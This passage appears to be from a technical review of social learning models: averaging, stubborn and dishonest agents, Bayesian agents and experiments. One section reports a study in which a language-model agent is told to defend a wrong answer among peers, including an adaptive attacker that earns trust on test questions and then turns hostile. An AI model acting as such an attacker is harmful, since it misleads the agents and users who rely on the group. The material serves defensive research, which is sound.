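Their theorem assumes that the matrices are independent across rounds and of the signals. It replaces regular connection with periods called epochs. In an epoch, every agent's belief reaches a set of agents whose signals can together distinguish every false state from the true one. The belief reaches each of them with at least a fixed weight, at a time when that agent also gives its own evidence at least that weight. Beliefs flow toward the informed agents, as in the proof for fixed networks, where an informed agent's belief in a false state can vanish only if the beliefs it includes vanish too. Epochs must have bounded length, but the gaps between them may grow without limit, as long as the epochs' probabilities add up to infinity.

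The theorem of Parasnis and colleagues also requires each agent's influence to stay above a fixed positive floor. The earlier proof tracked the logarithms of everyone's belief in the truth, weighted by influence, and these influences change when the average matrix changes from round to round. Doubly stochastic matrices meet the condition automatically because every influence is $1/n$. Balanced networks also meet it, as long as agents keep enough weight on themselves. A network is balanced if, in every round, each group gives outsiders at least a fixed fraction of the weight it receives from them. Golub and Jackson assumed a similar balance in growing crowds, but only for small groups.

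Parasnis and colleagues show that beliefs still converge to a consensus when no agent's evidence can identify the true state, provided the matrices are fixed in advance and connect everyone within time windows of bounded length.

Random silences also shift influence, which affects how fast the group learns. In Cemri, Bordignon and colleagues' *Asynchronous Social Learning*, agents average log odds, and each is silent at random in some rounds. An agent that would have listened to a silent one puts that weight on its own belief instead. The group learns the truth if the average weight matrix is primitive, and the rate at which it rejects false hypotheses depends on the agents' influences in that matrix. If everyone starts with Metropolis weights, an agent's influence is proportional to the share of rounds in which it speaks. Three agents who are silent 10%, 70% and 90% of the time have influences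 of 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13. If only the quietest can tell some false hypothesis from the truth, the group rejects that hypothesis at less than a quarter of the rate it would if no one were ever silent. The shift disappears if each failure cuts a link in both directions and both agents keep the weight, because the matrix then stays symmetric. Push-sum is another way to avoid the problem.

### Do large crowds with random meetings reach the truth?

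Huang and colleagues argue that the weights in a survey of a social network are averages over time, while actual conversations happen in some random order. They conclude that when people get only one round of evidence, "a large society almost always fails to converge to the truth", even if nobody has privileged influence. The published abstract uses the word "suggest" for this finding, whereas the 2018 working paper, Heidergott, Huang and Lindner's *Naive Learning in Social Networks with Random Communication*, used "We show".

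The evidence comes from a simulation in which agents stand in a ring and each round uses one of two sets of weights, chosen at random. One set gives more weight to neighbours towards the top of the ring, where agent 1 stands, and the other to neighbours towards the bottom. Either set used alone gives a few agents lasting influence, so the crowd is not wise. The average of the two sets is symmetric, so a crowd using it would be wise. But when the sets were drawn at random, crowds of 25 to 500 agents agreed on values that came no closer to the truth as the crowds grew.

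However, the simulation did not use the independent signals that Golub and Jackson assume. The larger runs drew the readings from a normal distribution and then sorted them, so that agent 1 always had the highest and the last agent the lowest. As a result, any drift of influence around the ring produces an error. If the draws happen to leave all the influence spread evenly over the first half of the ring, which has the highest readings, the consensus is about 0.8 standard deviations too high, however large the crowd. With 500 unsorted readings, the typical error would be 0.06 standard deviations, because that half would be an ordinary sample of 250 people. The simulation therefore doesn't show that this crowd fails when signals are independent.

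Huang and colleagues also define wisdom very strictly, requiring the crowd to approach the truth on every possible sequence of draws. That includes the sequence that picks the same unwise network forever, which has probability zero. A crowd therefore fails if any network it can draw is unwise. They do accept that a crowd is wise if the weight matrix is symmetric in every round.

Mudekereza replaces the definition with one based on convergence in probability and finds an exact condition for wisdom. If the process that generates the networks doesn't change over time, and there is some chance that all beliefs eventually mix, then a growing crowd is wise if and only if the expected value of the largest influence goes to zero. Randomness can even help. For example, agents in a one-way ring never agree if each copies the next outright, but random self-weights make the ring wise.

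Both sides agree that one kind of crowd is not wise. Huang and colleagues describe a shock after which everybody first hears the same expert in the media and adopts that expert's view almost completely. Later conversations can't move beliefs outside the narrow range that remains. If the chance of such a first round is 5% at every crowd size, the expected largest influence stays near 5% or higher, so the crowd isn't wise by Mudekereza's condition either.

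## What do stubborn agents, dishonest agents and a shared AI aggregator do to the result?

The results so far assume that every agent follows the averaging rule, and a single exception can undo them. Suppose that in the star of four, the leaf who read 42 kg never changes its mind, while the other three keep their Metropolis weights:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1/4 & 1/4 & 1/4 & 1/4 \\ 1/4 & 3/4 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/4 & 0 & 3/4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

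The last leaf is now stubborn and takes in no one else's beliefs, so the network is not strongly connected. The columns of the weight matrix sum to 3/4, 1, 1 and 5/4, so the weights are not doubly stochastic either. The stubborn leaf is the only closed group in the network, so everyone converges to its reading of 42 kg, although the mean of the four readings was 50 kg. The other three readings no longer affect the result, and the group would still agree on 42 kg if they had all been 62 kg.

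The others move toward 42 kg slowly. After ten rounds the hub holds 45.8 kg and the other two leaves about 47. The remaining distance to 42 falls tenfold every 33 rounds, compared with every 8 rounds when all four agents followed the rule. Giving the stubborn agent less weight slows the process further but doesn't change the final value. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) states the general result that one agent who never moves draws every agreeable agent connected to it to its own initial opinion. A dishonest agent who keeps repeating the same false number has the same effect as an honest one who never updates.

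With two stubborn agents, the others' beliefs end up between theirs. If the leaves at 42 and 50 never change their beliefs, the hub and the remaining leaf settle at 46, and the group never agrees.

### Agents who hold on to their first opinion

Most people are neither fully open nor fully closed. In the 1960s the psychologist Robert Abelson noticed that averaging models nearly always ended in agreement, and wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get the lasting splits seen in real communities. In Friedkin and Johnsen's model, agents can keep some weight on their first opinion in every round:

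$$x(t+1) = \Lambda W x(t) + (I - \Lambda)\,x(0).$$

Here $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix whose entry $\lambda_i$, between 0 and 1, is agent *i*'s susceptibility to influence. An agent with $\lambda_i = 1$ follows DeGroot's rule, and one with $\lambda_i = 0$ never changes its belief. Anchored agents are those with $\lambda_i$ below 1.

If every agent is anchored or hears an anchored agent, directly or through others, then Proskurnikov and Tempo show that beliefs converge to

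$$x(\infty) = (I - \Lambda W)^{-1}(I - \Lambda)\,x(0).$$

In a strongly connected network, one anchored agent is enough to make beliefs settle, as *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) restates. The network does not have to be aperiodic. If the two agents who copy each other's beliefs each keep a tenth of their weight on their first readings of 30 and 18, they stop oscillating and settle at 24.3 and 23.7. According to *Novel Multidimensional Models of Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2015), a model without this stability always contains a subgroup that follows DeGroot's rule and ignores everyone else. Lasting oscillation has to start in such a subgroup, but it can spread to anchored agents who listen to it.

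Partly stubborn agents generally do not reach consensus. Suppose all four people on the dock use Metropolis weights and always keep a tenth of their weight on their first reading. The hub ends at 51.2 kg and the leaves at 49.6, 50.8 and 48.4 kg. The mean is still 50 kg, because doubly stochastic weights preserve it when everyone is equally stubborn. But each agent's final belief keeps at least a tenth of the error in their first reading, however many people join, so a large crowd can be right on average while each member stays noticeably wrong.

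Unequal anchoring does much more damage. If only the hub keeps a tenth of its weight on its first reading and the leaves keep none, all four converge to 62 kg. The formula gives no weight to the first opinion of an agent who isn't anchored, so if only one agent is anchored, even slightly, its first opinion determines the result.

### Forceful agents who sometimes listen

In *Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and ParandehGheibi, 2009), even the most forceful agents occasionally change their minds. Agents meet in random pairs and usually both move their beliefs to the midpoint. But in some meetings a forceful agent keeps its belief while the other moves at least halfway towards it. Since every agent sometimes listens, the group reaches consensus with probability 1. The consensus value depends on the order of the meetings, so the results describe each agent's average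 influence. The journal version is *Spread of (mis)information in social networks* (2010).

Without forceful meetings, every matrix is doubly stochastic and the group agrees on the plain mean. Let $q$ be the chance that a given meeting is forceful, $\bar s$ the vector of average influences, and $\lambda_2$ the second-largest eigenvalue of the average matrix that the same meetings would produce if nobody were forceful. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that

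$$\Big(\sum_i \big(\bar s_i - \tfrac1n\big)^2\Big)^{1/2} \le \frac{q}{1-\lambda_2}.$$

Forceful agents therefore do less harm in networks where beliefs mix quickly, because the rest of the group moderates their views before those views spread. In a divided network, a forceful agent hears mostly from agents it has already influenced.

The bound can be very loose. Suppose that any two of 100 people are equally likely to meet, and that one of them, the forceful agent, moves to the midpoint in meetings it starts but keeps its belief in meetings others start. Then $q$ is 1/100 and $1-\lambda_2$ is 1/99, so the bound is 0.99, which is almost no restriction. The forceful agent's actual influence is $2/(n+1)$ with $n = 100$, or about 2%, twice an equal share. If it moved in only one in a hundred of its meetings, it would have about half of all the influence.

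The paper concludes that a fixed number of forceful agents, each with limited reach, stop mattering as the crowd grows if $1-\lambda_2$ stays above a positive constant. That condition can't hold when one pair meets at a time, because each meeting changes only two beliefs and $1-\lambda_2$ is therefore at most $1/(n-1)$. The conclusion still holds in the example, since $2/(n+1)$ goes to zero as $n$ grows.

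A forceful agent's influence also depends on whom it sways. Acemoglu and colleagues consider six agents in two clusters of three, joined by a single link. If the forceful agent sits at one end of that link and sways the person at the other end, everyone in its cluster has 25% more than an equal share of influence, and everyone in the other cluster has 25% less. The forceful agent's neighbours gain as much as it does because their views shape what it passes on. If it instead sways someone in its own cluster, it has 18% more than an equal share, that person has 18% less, and the other four keep equal shares.

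### Ignoring the extremes

Engineers who expect some agents to send false reports often use trimmed averaging. Suppose each agent hears from at most *F* liars. In each round, an honest agent discards the *F* highest beliefs above its own and the *F* lowest below it, or all the beliefs on a side that has fewer than *F*. It then averages the rest with its own. Any false report that remains is within the range of honest beliefs. If it is above the agent's own belief, the agent has discarded *F* reports at least as high, and at least one of those must be honest because at most *F* − 1 can come from the other liars. The same argument applies to false reports below the agent's own belief.

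Suppose everyone on the dock hears everyone else, with *F* = 1 and equal weights on the values left after trimming, and the person who read 42 kg reports 0 in every round. Under plain averaging, the other three would converge to 0. With trimming, they converge to 48 kg, or to 56 kg if the liar always reports 100 instead. The liar can therefore still move the consensus by 8 kg by switching from one false report to the other, but cannot push it outside the range of the honest readings, which were 62, 46 and 50 kg.

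Trimming protects against liars, but it also shifts the result when everyone is honest. The four people then reach 48 kg instead of the mean of 50, because the rule trims the high reading of 62 as suspect.

Trimming also needs many more links than plain averaging. Two groups of fifty, each fully connected inside, reach consensus under plain averaging if every member also hears one person in the other group. With trimming at *F* = 1, if everyone in one group starts at 30 and everyone in the other at 18, each agent discards the one outside value and the groups never agree. Agreement therefore requires that, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one contains somebody who hears more than *F* people outside that group. Hearing $2F+1$ outsiders is always enough, because after the agent discards *F* of them, at least one of the remaining $F+1$ is honest. A fully connected group meets this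 stricter condition once it has $4F+1$ members, though the four on the dock reached agreement with fewer. A star fails because each leaf hears only the hub and discards its value whenever they disagree.

When evidence keeps arriving, the other agents cannot tell a lone expert from a liar. In the ring of seven, each false state had only one agent who could expose it, so a group guarding against even one liar could not safely act on that agent's word. To withstand $F$ liars, a group needs at least $2F+1$ agents who can expose each false state. With only $2F$, half of them could be lying, and the rest of the group could not tell which half.

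### Trust as a defence for language-model agents

Abedini and colleagues study the same problem in groups of language-model agents that discuss a question. They model each agent with a version of the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, in which the agent puts some weight on its first belief, some on its current belief and the rest on its peers' beliefs. These weights combine into one number, $\psi$, which measures how far peers pull an agent away from its first belief in the long run.

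The attacker never changes its belief, and its power is its share of the group's average final belief. With six agents, $\psi = 1/2$ and equal attention to all neighbours, this share is 58% for an attacker at the hub of a star, 23% for one at a leaf and 31% for one in a fully connected group. As the group grows, the leaf's share and the share in a fully connected group go to zero, but the hub's share stays at $\psi$ or above. Abedini and colleagues derive three defences: add honest agents, make them hold more firmly to their first beliefs, or reduce their trust in the attacker, which is the weight they give it. Firmer beliefs also make it harder for honest agents to agree, so the study focuses on trust.

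The experiments used six language models on two sets of 100 multiple-choice questions, mostly in groups of six over ten rounds. One agent was told to defend a wrong answer. When fitted to rounds 0 to 7, the averaging model explained 77% to 97% of the variation in beliefs over the last three rounds, depending on the language model. An attack counted as successful when honest agents who began with the right answer gave it up. Averaged over language models and settings, this happened 65% of the time with the attacker at the hub, 33% in fully connected groups and 24% with the attacker at a leaf, the order the theory predicts.

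To defend the system, its owner checks agents' first answers on questions whose solutions the owner already knows. Each message then carries its sender's trust score, and agents have instructions to weight the message accordingly. In the warm-up version, the owner sets each agent's score once, as the square of its accuracy on ten test questions. In the sparse version, the owner updates the scores on a random fifth of the real questions. The table gives the share of successful attacks. An adaptive attacker answers the warm-up questions correctly and turns hostile afterwards.

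| Language model | No defence | Sparse | Warm-up | Warm-up, adaptive attacker | Both, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

The defence usually works well against an ordinary attacker. The study reports improvement for every model, but sparse updates made MiniMax M2.5 worse. Against an adaptive attacker, frozen trust is much worse than no defence, because the attacker earns a high score and never loses it. Combining the two versions repairs most of the damage, but beats no defence for only two of the five models. The method also relies on an owner who knows some of the right answers.

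### An AI system that everybody consults

An AI system can disturb the averaging without anyone being stubborn or dishonest. In Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, an AI aggregator learns from what people believe and feeds its output back to them. Write $m(t)$ for its output. The AI keeps a share $\rho$ of its last output and fills the rest with a weighted average of current beliefs, using training weights $\tau_i$ that sum to 1. Agent *i* gives the output a weight $\beta_i$ and applies its usual weights to the remainder:

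$$m(t+1) = \rho\,m(t) + (1-\rho)\sum_i \tau_i x_i(t), \qquad x_i(t+1) = \beta_i\,m(t) + (1-\beta_i)\sum_j w_{ij}x_j(t).$$

The AI is therefore one more node in the network. If $B$ is the diagonal matrix of the $\beta_i$, the enlarged matrix, with the AI first, is

$$\begin{pmatrix} \rho & (1-\rho)\,\tau \\ \beta & (I-B)W \end{pmatrix}.$$

The paper proves that this matrix is strongly connected and aperiodic if $W$ is too, $\rho$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, every $\beta_i$ is below 1, and at least one is above 0. Under these conditions, the AI learns from at least one person's beliefs, at least one person puts weight on the AI's output, and people still put weight on one another's beliefs. $W$ doesn't have to be aperiodic, because the AI's weight on its own last output creates a cycle of length 1. With $\rho = 1$, the AI would never retrain, and everyone would converge to its first output,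 as they did to the stubborn leaf's reading.

The AI has no reading of its own, so its first output is the training-weighted average of people's readings, $\tau x(0)$. Meanwhile, people average once among themselves and hold $Wx(0)$. If every $\beta_i$ is positive, the group then agrees on

$$\frac{(\tau + zW)\,x(0)}{1 + \sum_i z_i}, \qquad z = (1-\rho)\,\tau\,\big(I - (I-B)W\big)^{-1}.$$

The learning gap is the distance between this consensus and the plain mean of the readings.

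Take the star of four with equal-neighbour weights, which agreed on 52.4 kg without an AI. Let the AI train equally on all four people and keep 80% of its last output, and let everyone give it a weight of 0.2. Its first output is 50. After one round people hold 50, 54, 56 and 52. The entries of $z$ are 0.375 for the hub and 0.208 for each leaf, which sum to 1, and they average these beliefs to 52.5. The consensus is halfway between 50 and 52.5, at 51.25, so the AI has roughly halved the learning gap. Other settings give other results:

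| Training weight on the hub | Share of last output the AI keeps | Weight people give the AI | Consensus (kg) | Learning gap (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 52.40 | 2.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.2 | 51.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 52.05 | 2.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.2 | 50.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.2 | 54.70 | 4.70 |
| 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.2 | 56.96 | 6.96 |
| 0.087 | 0.80 | 0.2 | 50.00 | 0.00 |
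| 0.087 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 48.98 | 1.02 |

An AI that updates slowly keeps the readings as they were before the network distorted them. This helps if the training weights are good and hurts if they favour the hub. A training weight of 0.087 on the hub exactly cancels its excess influence, but only while people give the AI a weight of 0.2. If they give the AI more weight, the hub ends up with too little influence.

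The main theorem addresses this kind of fragility in a population with a majority and a minority, where people are more likely to be linked within their own group. When the majority is twice as large and links within groups are five times as likely as links across them, the majority has 67% of the people but 76% of the influence without an AI. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues look for training weights that shrink the learning gap for every degree of segregation in some range and for every pattern of reliance on the AI. Essentially no weights do this if the AI updates faster than a certain threshold, but a range of weights does if it updates more slowly. The test is demanding because it includes cases where one group hardly uses the AI and the other uses little else. A fast AI can still help in a particular network, as it did slightly in the star.

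Weighting the AI's training data towards either group can do harm. When the majority is twice the size of the minority, giving the majority more than 80% of the training weight always widens the gap, and more segregation widens it further. When people rely on the AI only a little, weighting towards the minority helps at moderate levels of segregation but hurts at low and high ones.

The paper also compares one global aggregator with two local ones. There are two topics, and each group has first-hand information about only one of them. Each local aggregator trains only on the group that knows its topic, and that group relies on it more than the other does. The truth on each topic is 1, and people who know nothing about it start at 0. Local aggregators always bring the group closer to the truth on both topics than no AI would. Replacing them with a global one moves the group further from the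 truth on at least one topic.

A global AI applies the same weights to both topics, so the two groups' influences sum to 1, and so do the two learning gaps. The gaps also sum to 1 without any AI, so a global AI can narrow one only by widening the other by the same amount. Local AIs shrink both. In the example above, the gaps without an AI are 0.24 on the majority's topic and 0.76 on the minority's. If the local AIs keep 80% of their last output, and each is given a weight of 0.3 by the group that knows its topic and 0.1 by the other group, the gaps fall to 0.08 and 0.31.

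This comparison depends heavily on the assumption that uninformed people start with a belief of 0, which everyone else averages in. If uninformed people instead stayed silent until they heard something, like the uninformed villagers in Banerjee and colleagues' simulations, both groups would reach the truth on both topics under either design.

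## Do fully rational agents need the same conditions?

One stubborn leaf could pull the whole star to 42 kg because the others counted its reading again in every round. A Bayesian agent counts the reading only once, because it treats a neighbour's opinion as evidence about what the neighbour has seen and works out how much of that evidence it already has.

Suppose four fully rational agents weigh the canoe with equally accurate scales, no prior opinion about its weight, and full knowledge of who talks to whom. The hub reads 62 kg and the three leaves read 46, 50 and 42. After one round the hub holds 50 and the leaves hold 54, 56 and 52, as they would under equal-neighbour weights. In the second round, an averaging hub moves to 53 because the leaves' estimates count its own 62 again. The Bayesian hub stays at 50 because it recognises that each leaf's estimate is the mean of two readings it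 already knows, such as 54 from 62 and 46. Each leaf recognises that the hub's 50 is the mean of all four readings and adopts it, so the whole group holds the exact mean after two rounds. If the leaf that read 42 refuses to update and the others know this, the others still settle on 50.

No fixed weight matrix describes fully rational agents. A leaf puts half its weight on the hub's report in the first round and all of it in the second, and after that the reports contain nothing new. Double stochasticity, which gave every reading an equal share of the consensus, therefore has no direct counterpart. Bayesian agents achieve equal shares by tracing where each number came from, though they would give more weight to a reading from a more accurate scale. Aperiodicity is unnecessary because the agents remember what they have heard. The two agents who swapped 30 and 18 forever would both move to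 24 and stay there.

In return, each agent must know the whole network and the accuracy of everyone's scale, and must be able to rely on the others to reason the same way.

### Agreement without pooled information

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people with the same prior must assign an event the same probability if their probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed that two people with the same prior can reach this point by taking turns stating their probabilities, provided there are finitely many things they might have observed. Each statement rules out the observations that would have led the speaker to a different number. Eventually the statements rule out nothing more, and the probabilities are common knowledge and therefore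 equal.

This process can leave both people more confident than either was at first, which averaging cannot do. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the website LessWrong gives an example with a coin that is equally likely to be one that lands heads 90% of the time or one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone tosses it twice. Two people each see one toss, picked at random, and neither knows which toss the other saw. Both saw heads, so both are 90% sure that the coin favours heads. Averagers would stay at 90%. But when one person says "90%", the other learns that this person saw heads too, and moves to 94%. Two separate heads would justify 99%, but there is an even chance that both people saw the same toss. The first speaker then also moves to 94%. If they had said which toss they saw, they would have ended at 90% if it was the same toss and 99% if it was not.

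Exchanging beliefs sometimes teaches agents nothing. In another of the review's examples, two people each roll a fair die in private and estimate the probability that the rolls match. Whatever they rolled, both say 1/6, so they never change their minds, although comparing the dice would settle the question. The two agents who each watched a coin and had to work out whether the coins always matched failed for the same reason, and exact reasoning wouldn't help them either.

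Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that such cases are rare. If the dice are slightly loaded, so that each face has its own probability between 16.4% and 17.0%, someone who says "17.0%" has revealed a six. For almost every prior, one exchange brings the two to the belief they would hold if they pooled their information. This requires exact numbers, though, because if they rounded to the nearest per cent, "17%" would leave five of the six faces possible.

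A conversation between rational people can also look irrational. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) construct a case in which two people, between them, state a probability of 1/4 four times in a row and then both switch to 3/4. They prove that any finite exchange of probabilities could be the start of a rational conversation, as long as nobody contradicts a speaker who claims certainty.

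### Acting once, in turn

People often see what others do but not what they believe. Suppose people choose one after another between two restaurants. Everyone sees all the earlier choices and has a private tip that is right two times in three. If the first two choose the same restaurant, the third should follow them even if their own tip disagrees, since two tips outweigh one. The fourth learns nothing from the third's choice, so they should follow too, and so should everyone after them. If people with balanced evidence follow their own tip, the crowd ends up at the worse restaurant one time in five, however many people come.

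In *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (2008; journal version 2011), Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues let each agent see only some of the earlier actions. Agents know whose actions they see, but not whose actions those people saw. Asymptotic learning occurs if the probability that the *n*-th agent acts correctly goes to 1 as *n* grows. Despite the name, this is closer to wisdom in Golub and Jackson's sense.

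Two conditions together guarantee success. The first is that private beliefs are **unbounded**, which means that signals can be arbitrarily strong evidence for either state. Normally distributed readings have this property, but the restaurant tips do not, because they never shift the odds by more than 2 to 1. The second is that the network has **expanding observations**, which means that for any fixed *K*, the chance that agent *n* sees nobody beyond the first *K* agents goes to zero as *n* grows.

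An agent who sees one earlier action can do at least as well by copying it. With unbounded beliefs, the agent can do strictly better, because it sometimes gets a signal strong enough to justify overruling a mistake. These improvements add up along chains of observation, and expanding observations make the chains long. Seeing one randomly chosen predecessor is enough for learning. But if each agent sees every predecessor independently with probability $3/(n-1)$, about 5% of agents see nobody, and their error rate never improves.

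This condition is much weaker than vanishing influence, which Golub and Jackson found necessary for averagers. Suppose every agent sees agent 1 and one random predecessor. If these agents averaged repeatedly, agent 1, who listens to nobody, would determine the consensus. Bayesian agents know that everyone has seen agent 1's action and discount it accordingly, so agent 1's prominence may slow learning but can't prevent it. Learning fails only if a lasting share of later agents can see only members of some fixed finite group.

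With bounded beliefs, agents fail to learn the truth on most standard networks, including those where they see all earlier actions or only one. Acemoglu and colleagues found an exception, in which agent *n* sees nobody with probability $1/n$ and everybody before it otherwise. Only about 14 of the first million agents then decide alone, but the total keeps growing. These agents follow their own signals, so they disagree with a wrong majority more often than with a right one, and later agents can learn from their disagreement. The chance of deciding alone must go to zero. If every prime-numbered agent decided alone, those agents would keep making mistakes at the same rate.

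### Guessing again and again

Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2018), in *Asymptotic Learning on Bayesian Social Networks*, study agents who each get one signal and then, in every round, announce their best guess between two states after seeing their neighbours' earlier guesses. If links run both ways and private beliefs are non-atomic, the probability that everyone settles on the truth goes to 1 as the network grows, whatever its shape. Beliefs are non-atomic when no single belief has positive probability, as when readings come from a continuous scale. The result holds even if signals are weak and there is a limit on how strong any of them can be.

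The core of the proof concerns infinite connected networks in which nobody has more than some fixed number of neighbours. Non-atomic beliefs ensure that all agents end up favouring the same state, or all find the two equally likely. Suppose that in the least favourable network they end up right with a probability $p$ below 1. Agents far apart have almost independent evidence, yet their guesses eventually coincide. Mossel and colleagues use this to find an agent with access to three nearly independent guesses, each right with a probability close to $p$. Combining the three is better than relying on one. If $p$ were 0.8, for example, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. The agent would then be right with a probability above $p$, which is a contradiction, so $p$ must equal 1.

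A growing star is never wise when agents average with equal-neighbour weights, but fully rational agents learn the truth on it under Mossel and colleagues' conditions. The hub sees everyone's first guess, and the leaves can then learn from the hub's second guess.

Rational agents can also do worse than averagers when they see only their neighbours' guesses, because a guess carries much less information than a number. In a line where each agent gets a yes-or-no signal that is right two times in three, private beliefs take only two values. If agents break ties in favour of their own signals, two neighbours with the same wrong signal never change their guesses. As a result, at least 5/27 of a long line, or about 19%, stays permanently wrong. If the same people averaged their signals as numbers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, a long line would settle near 2/3 when the answer is yes and near 1/3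 when it is no.

Rational agents can also fail to learn the truth when links run only one way. In another example from Mossel and colleagues, five "royals" all watch one another, while the commoners stand in a line and watch the royals and their own neighbours. One royal watches one commoner, so the network is strongly connected. If signals are weak and first guesses are right 60% of the time, all five royals start out wrong about 1% of the time, however many commoners there are, and the commoners then follow them. A crowd that averaged beliefs would also fail if it gave the royals a fixed share of its weight. Rational agents avoid this failure if, whenever one agent watches another, information can return along a path of limited length, and two-way links are the simplest way to ensure this.

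### How fast can actions spread information?

In a fixed group with new signals in every round, the question is speed. Brandl (2025), in *The Social Learning Barrier*, considers agents who each receive a new private signal, see their neighbours' past actions and then act. For any number of agents, any network and any strategies, some agent's error exponent is at most

$$\min_{\theta \neq \theta'} \max_i D_i(\theta,\theta'),$$

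where $D_i(\theta,\theta')$ is the divergence of agent *i*'s signals between two states when $\theta$ is true. If all agents have equally good signals, the cap is one agent's divergence for the hardest pair of states.

To see why, suppose that state A is true and everyone is choosing correctly. For errors to shrink like $e^{-rt}$, an agent must almost never dissent, even when its own signals point to B. Over *t* rounds, the signals that would make it dissent are typically at most about $e^{Dt}$ times as likely in state B as in state A. If $r$ is above $D$, dissent is therefore so rare in state B too that, with positive probability, everyone keeps choosing A's action forever and the group fails to learn.

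For two states and yes-or-no signals, the cap is easy to calculate:

| Each signal is right | Exponent of an agent alone | Cap on the slowest agent | Exponent of four agents who share signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.020 | 0.081 | 0.082 |
| 75% | 0.144 | 0.549 | 0.575 |
| 90% | 0.511 | 1.758 | 2.043 |

Four agents who see one another's signals therefore learn faster than the slowest member of any group, however large, whose members see only actions. Averagers can also exceed the cap. At 75% accuracy, a hundred agents who average log odds with primitive doubly stochastic weights have an exponent of 14.4, the same as an observer who sees all the signals. They can do this despite processing information crudely because they exchange beliefs instead of actions.

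The cap applies to the slowest agent, and others can learn faster. If half the agents always act on their latest signal alone, the other half can learn quickly by watching them, but the first half never improves. Brandl also shows that everyone in a large, strongly connected group with independent signals can get close to the cap. If everyone sees everyone, they can do this by each following their own signals when those are decisive and otherwise copying the previous round's most popular action. Selfish agents wouldn't keep to this strategy, because each would do better by always copying the majority.

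Two earlier papers established caps for rational agents. Harel, Mossel, Strack and Tamuz (2021) covered agents who see everyone's actions and care only about the current round, and Huang, Strack and Tamuz (2024) covered agents in equilibrium on any strongly connected network. Brandl's cap holds for any behaviour, so it doesn't depend on rationality. It also allows different agents' signals to be correlated, and it is less than half the 2024 cap, though the 2021 cap is lower still in its special case. Nobody knows whether any equilibrium lets every agent learn faster than it would alone.

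The cap depends on each state having only one best action. If two actions were equally good, agents could signal through their choice between them without lowering their payoff.

### Predictors that learn from other predictors

Perfect Bayesian reasoning is infeasible for most real problems, and averaging ignores the data. Kearns, Roth and Ryu (2025), in *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning*, study an intermediate approach. Each agent sees some of the variables that help predict a number $y$, along with the predictions of agents earlier in a one-way network. It uses all of these to fit a regression, then passes on its own prediction.

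Even a short chain can lose information. Let $x_1$ and $y$ be independent standard normal variables and let $x_2 = y - x_1$, so that $y = x_1 + x_2$. Agent 1 sees only $x_1$, which is independent of $y$, so it always predicts 0. Agent 2 sees $x_2$ and agent 1's prediction, and its best prediction is $x_2/2$, with a mean squared error of 1/2. If a third agent sees $x_1$ and agent 2's prediction, it can double the prediction, add $x_1$ and get $y$ exactly.

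Seeing every variable once along the chain is therefore not enough, but seeing them all repeatedly is. If every *M* consecutive agents together see all the variables, the last agent on a path of length *D* has an error that exceeds that of the best possible linear prediction by at most a constant times $M/\sqrt{D}$. An agent can always copy its predecessor, so errors never rise along the path. They also can't fall below zero, so a long path must contain a stretch where they barely fall. Kearns and colleagues prove that the predictions barely change there either, even though each agent fits its own variables, so nearly the same prediction makes good use of all the variables.

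Adding more agents can't make up for a network that is too shallow. If a million agents each see $x_1$ or $x_2$ and report to a hub with no data of its own, the hub receives only zeros and copies of $x_2/2$, so its error stays at 1/2. The hub on the dock did better because each reading was informative by itself. For any depth *D*, Kearns and colleagues construct a problem that has a perfect linear predictor, but in which no agent gets its error below $1/(D+1)$ if each agent sees one variable and no path is longer than *D*. This is a worst case, and in their experiments on two real datasets, accuracy improved quickly with depth but was also strongly correlated with the number of agents feeding into a predictor.

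## Do people update by averaging?

Averagers and Bayesians often behave alike. In the star of four, both held the same beliefs after the first round, and the averagers counted the hub's reading again only in later rounds. An experiment to tell them apart therefore needs networks where their choices soon differ.

### Villagers and students

Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, ran the same game with 665 villagers in Karnataka in 2011 and 350 students at ITAM, a selective university in Mexico City, in 2017. They seated people in groups of seven, out of sight of one another, and gave each a map of who could see whose guesses. The players had to guess which of two bags had been picked at random. One bag held five yellow balls and two blue ones, and the other held two yellow and five blue. Each player received one private signal, which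 was right five times in seven, and in each round guessed again after seeing all their neighbours' earlier guesses. Games lasted six rounds on average, and a right guess could earn a villager most of a day's wage.

Because people reported only a colour, averaging amounts to majority rule. Someone who averages adopts whichever colour was more common last round among their own and their neighbours' guesses, and keeps their own guess if there is a tie.

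Earlier experiments had used three networks of three people each. In two of them, Bayesians and averagers with equal weights would have made identical guesses throughout, and in the third they differed mainly because of ties. In the working-paper version, Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2015) explain how they chose networks that better distinguish the two. They considered connected seven-person networks with two-way links in which everyone had at least two neighbours. For each one, they calculated how often Bayesians and averagers would guess differently, and how likely an experiment was to detect the difference given the noise in a pilot. Two of the chosen networks did best on these measures, one for distinguishing Bayesians from averagers with equal weights and the other from averagers who favour well-connected neighbours. The third consists of triangles joined at their corners.

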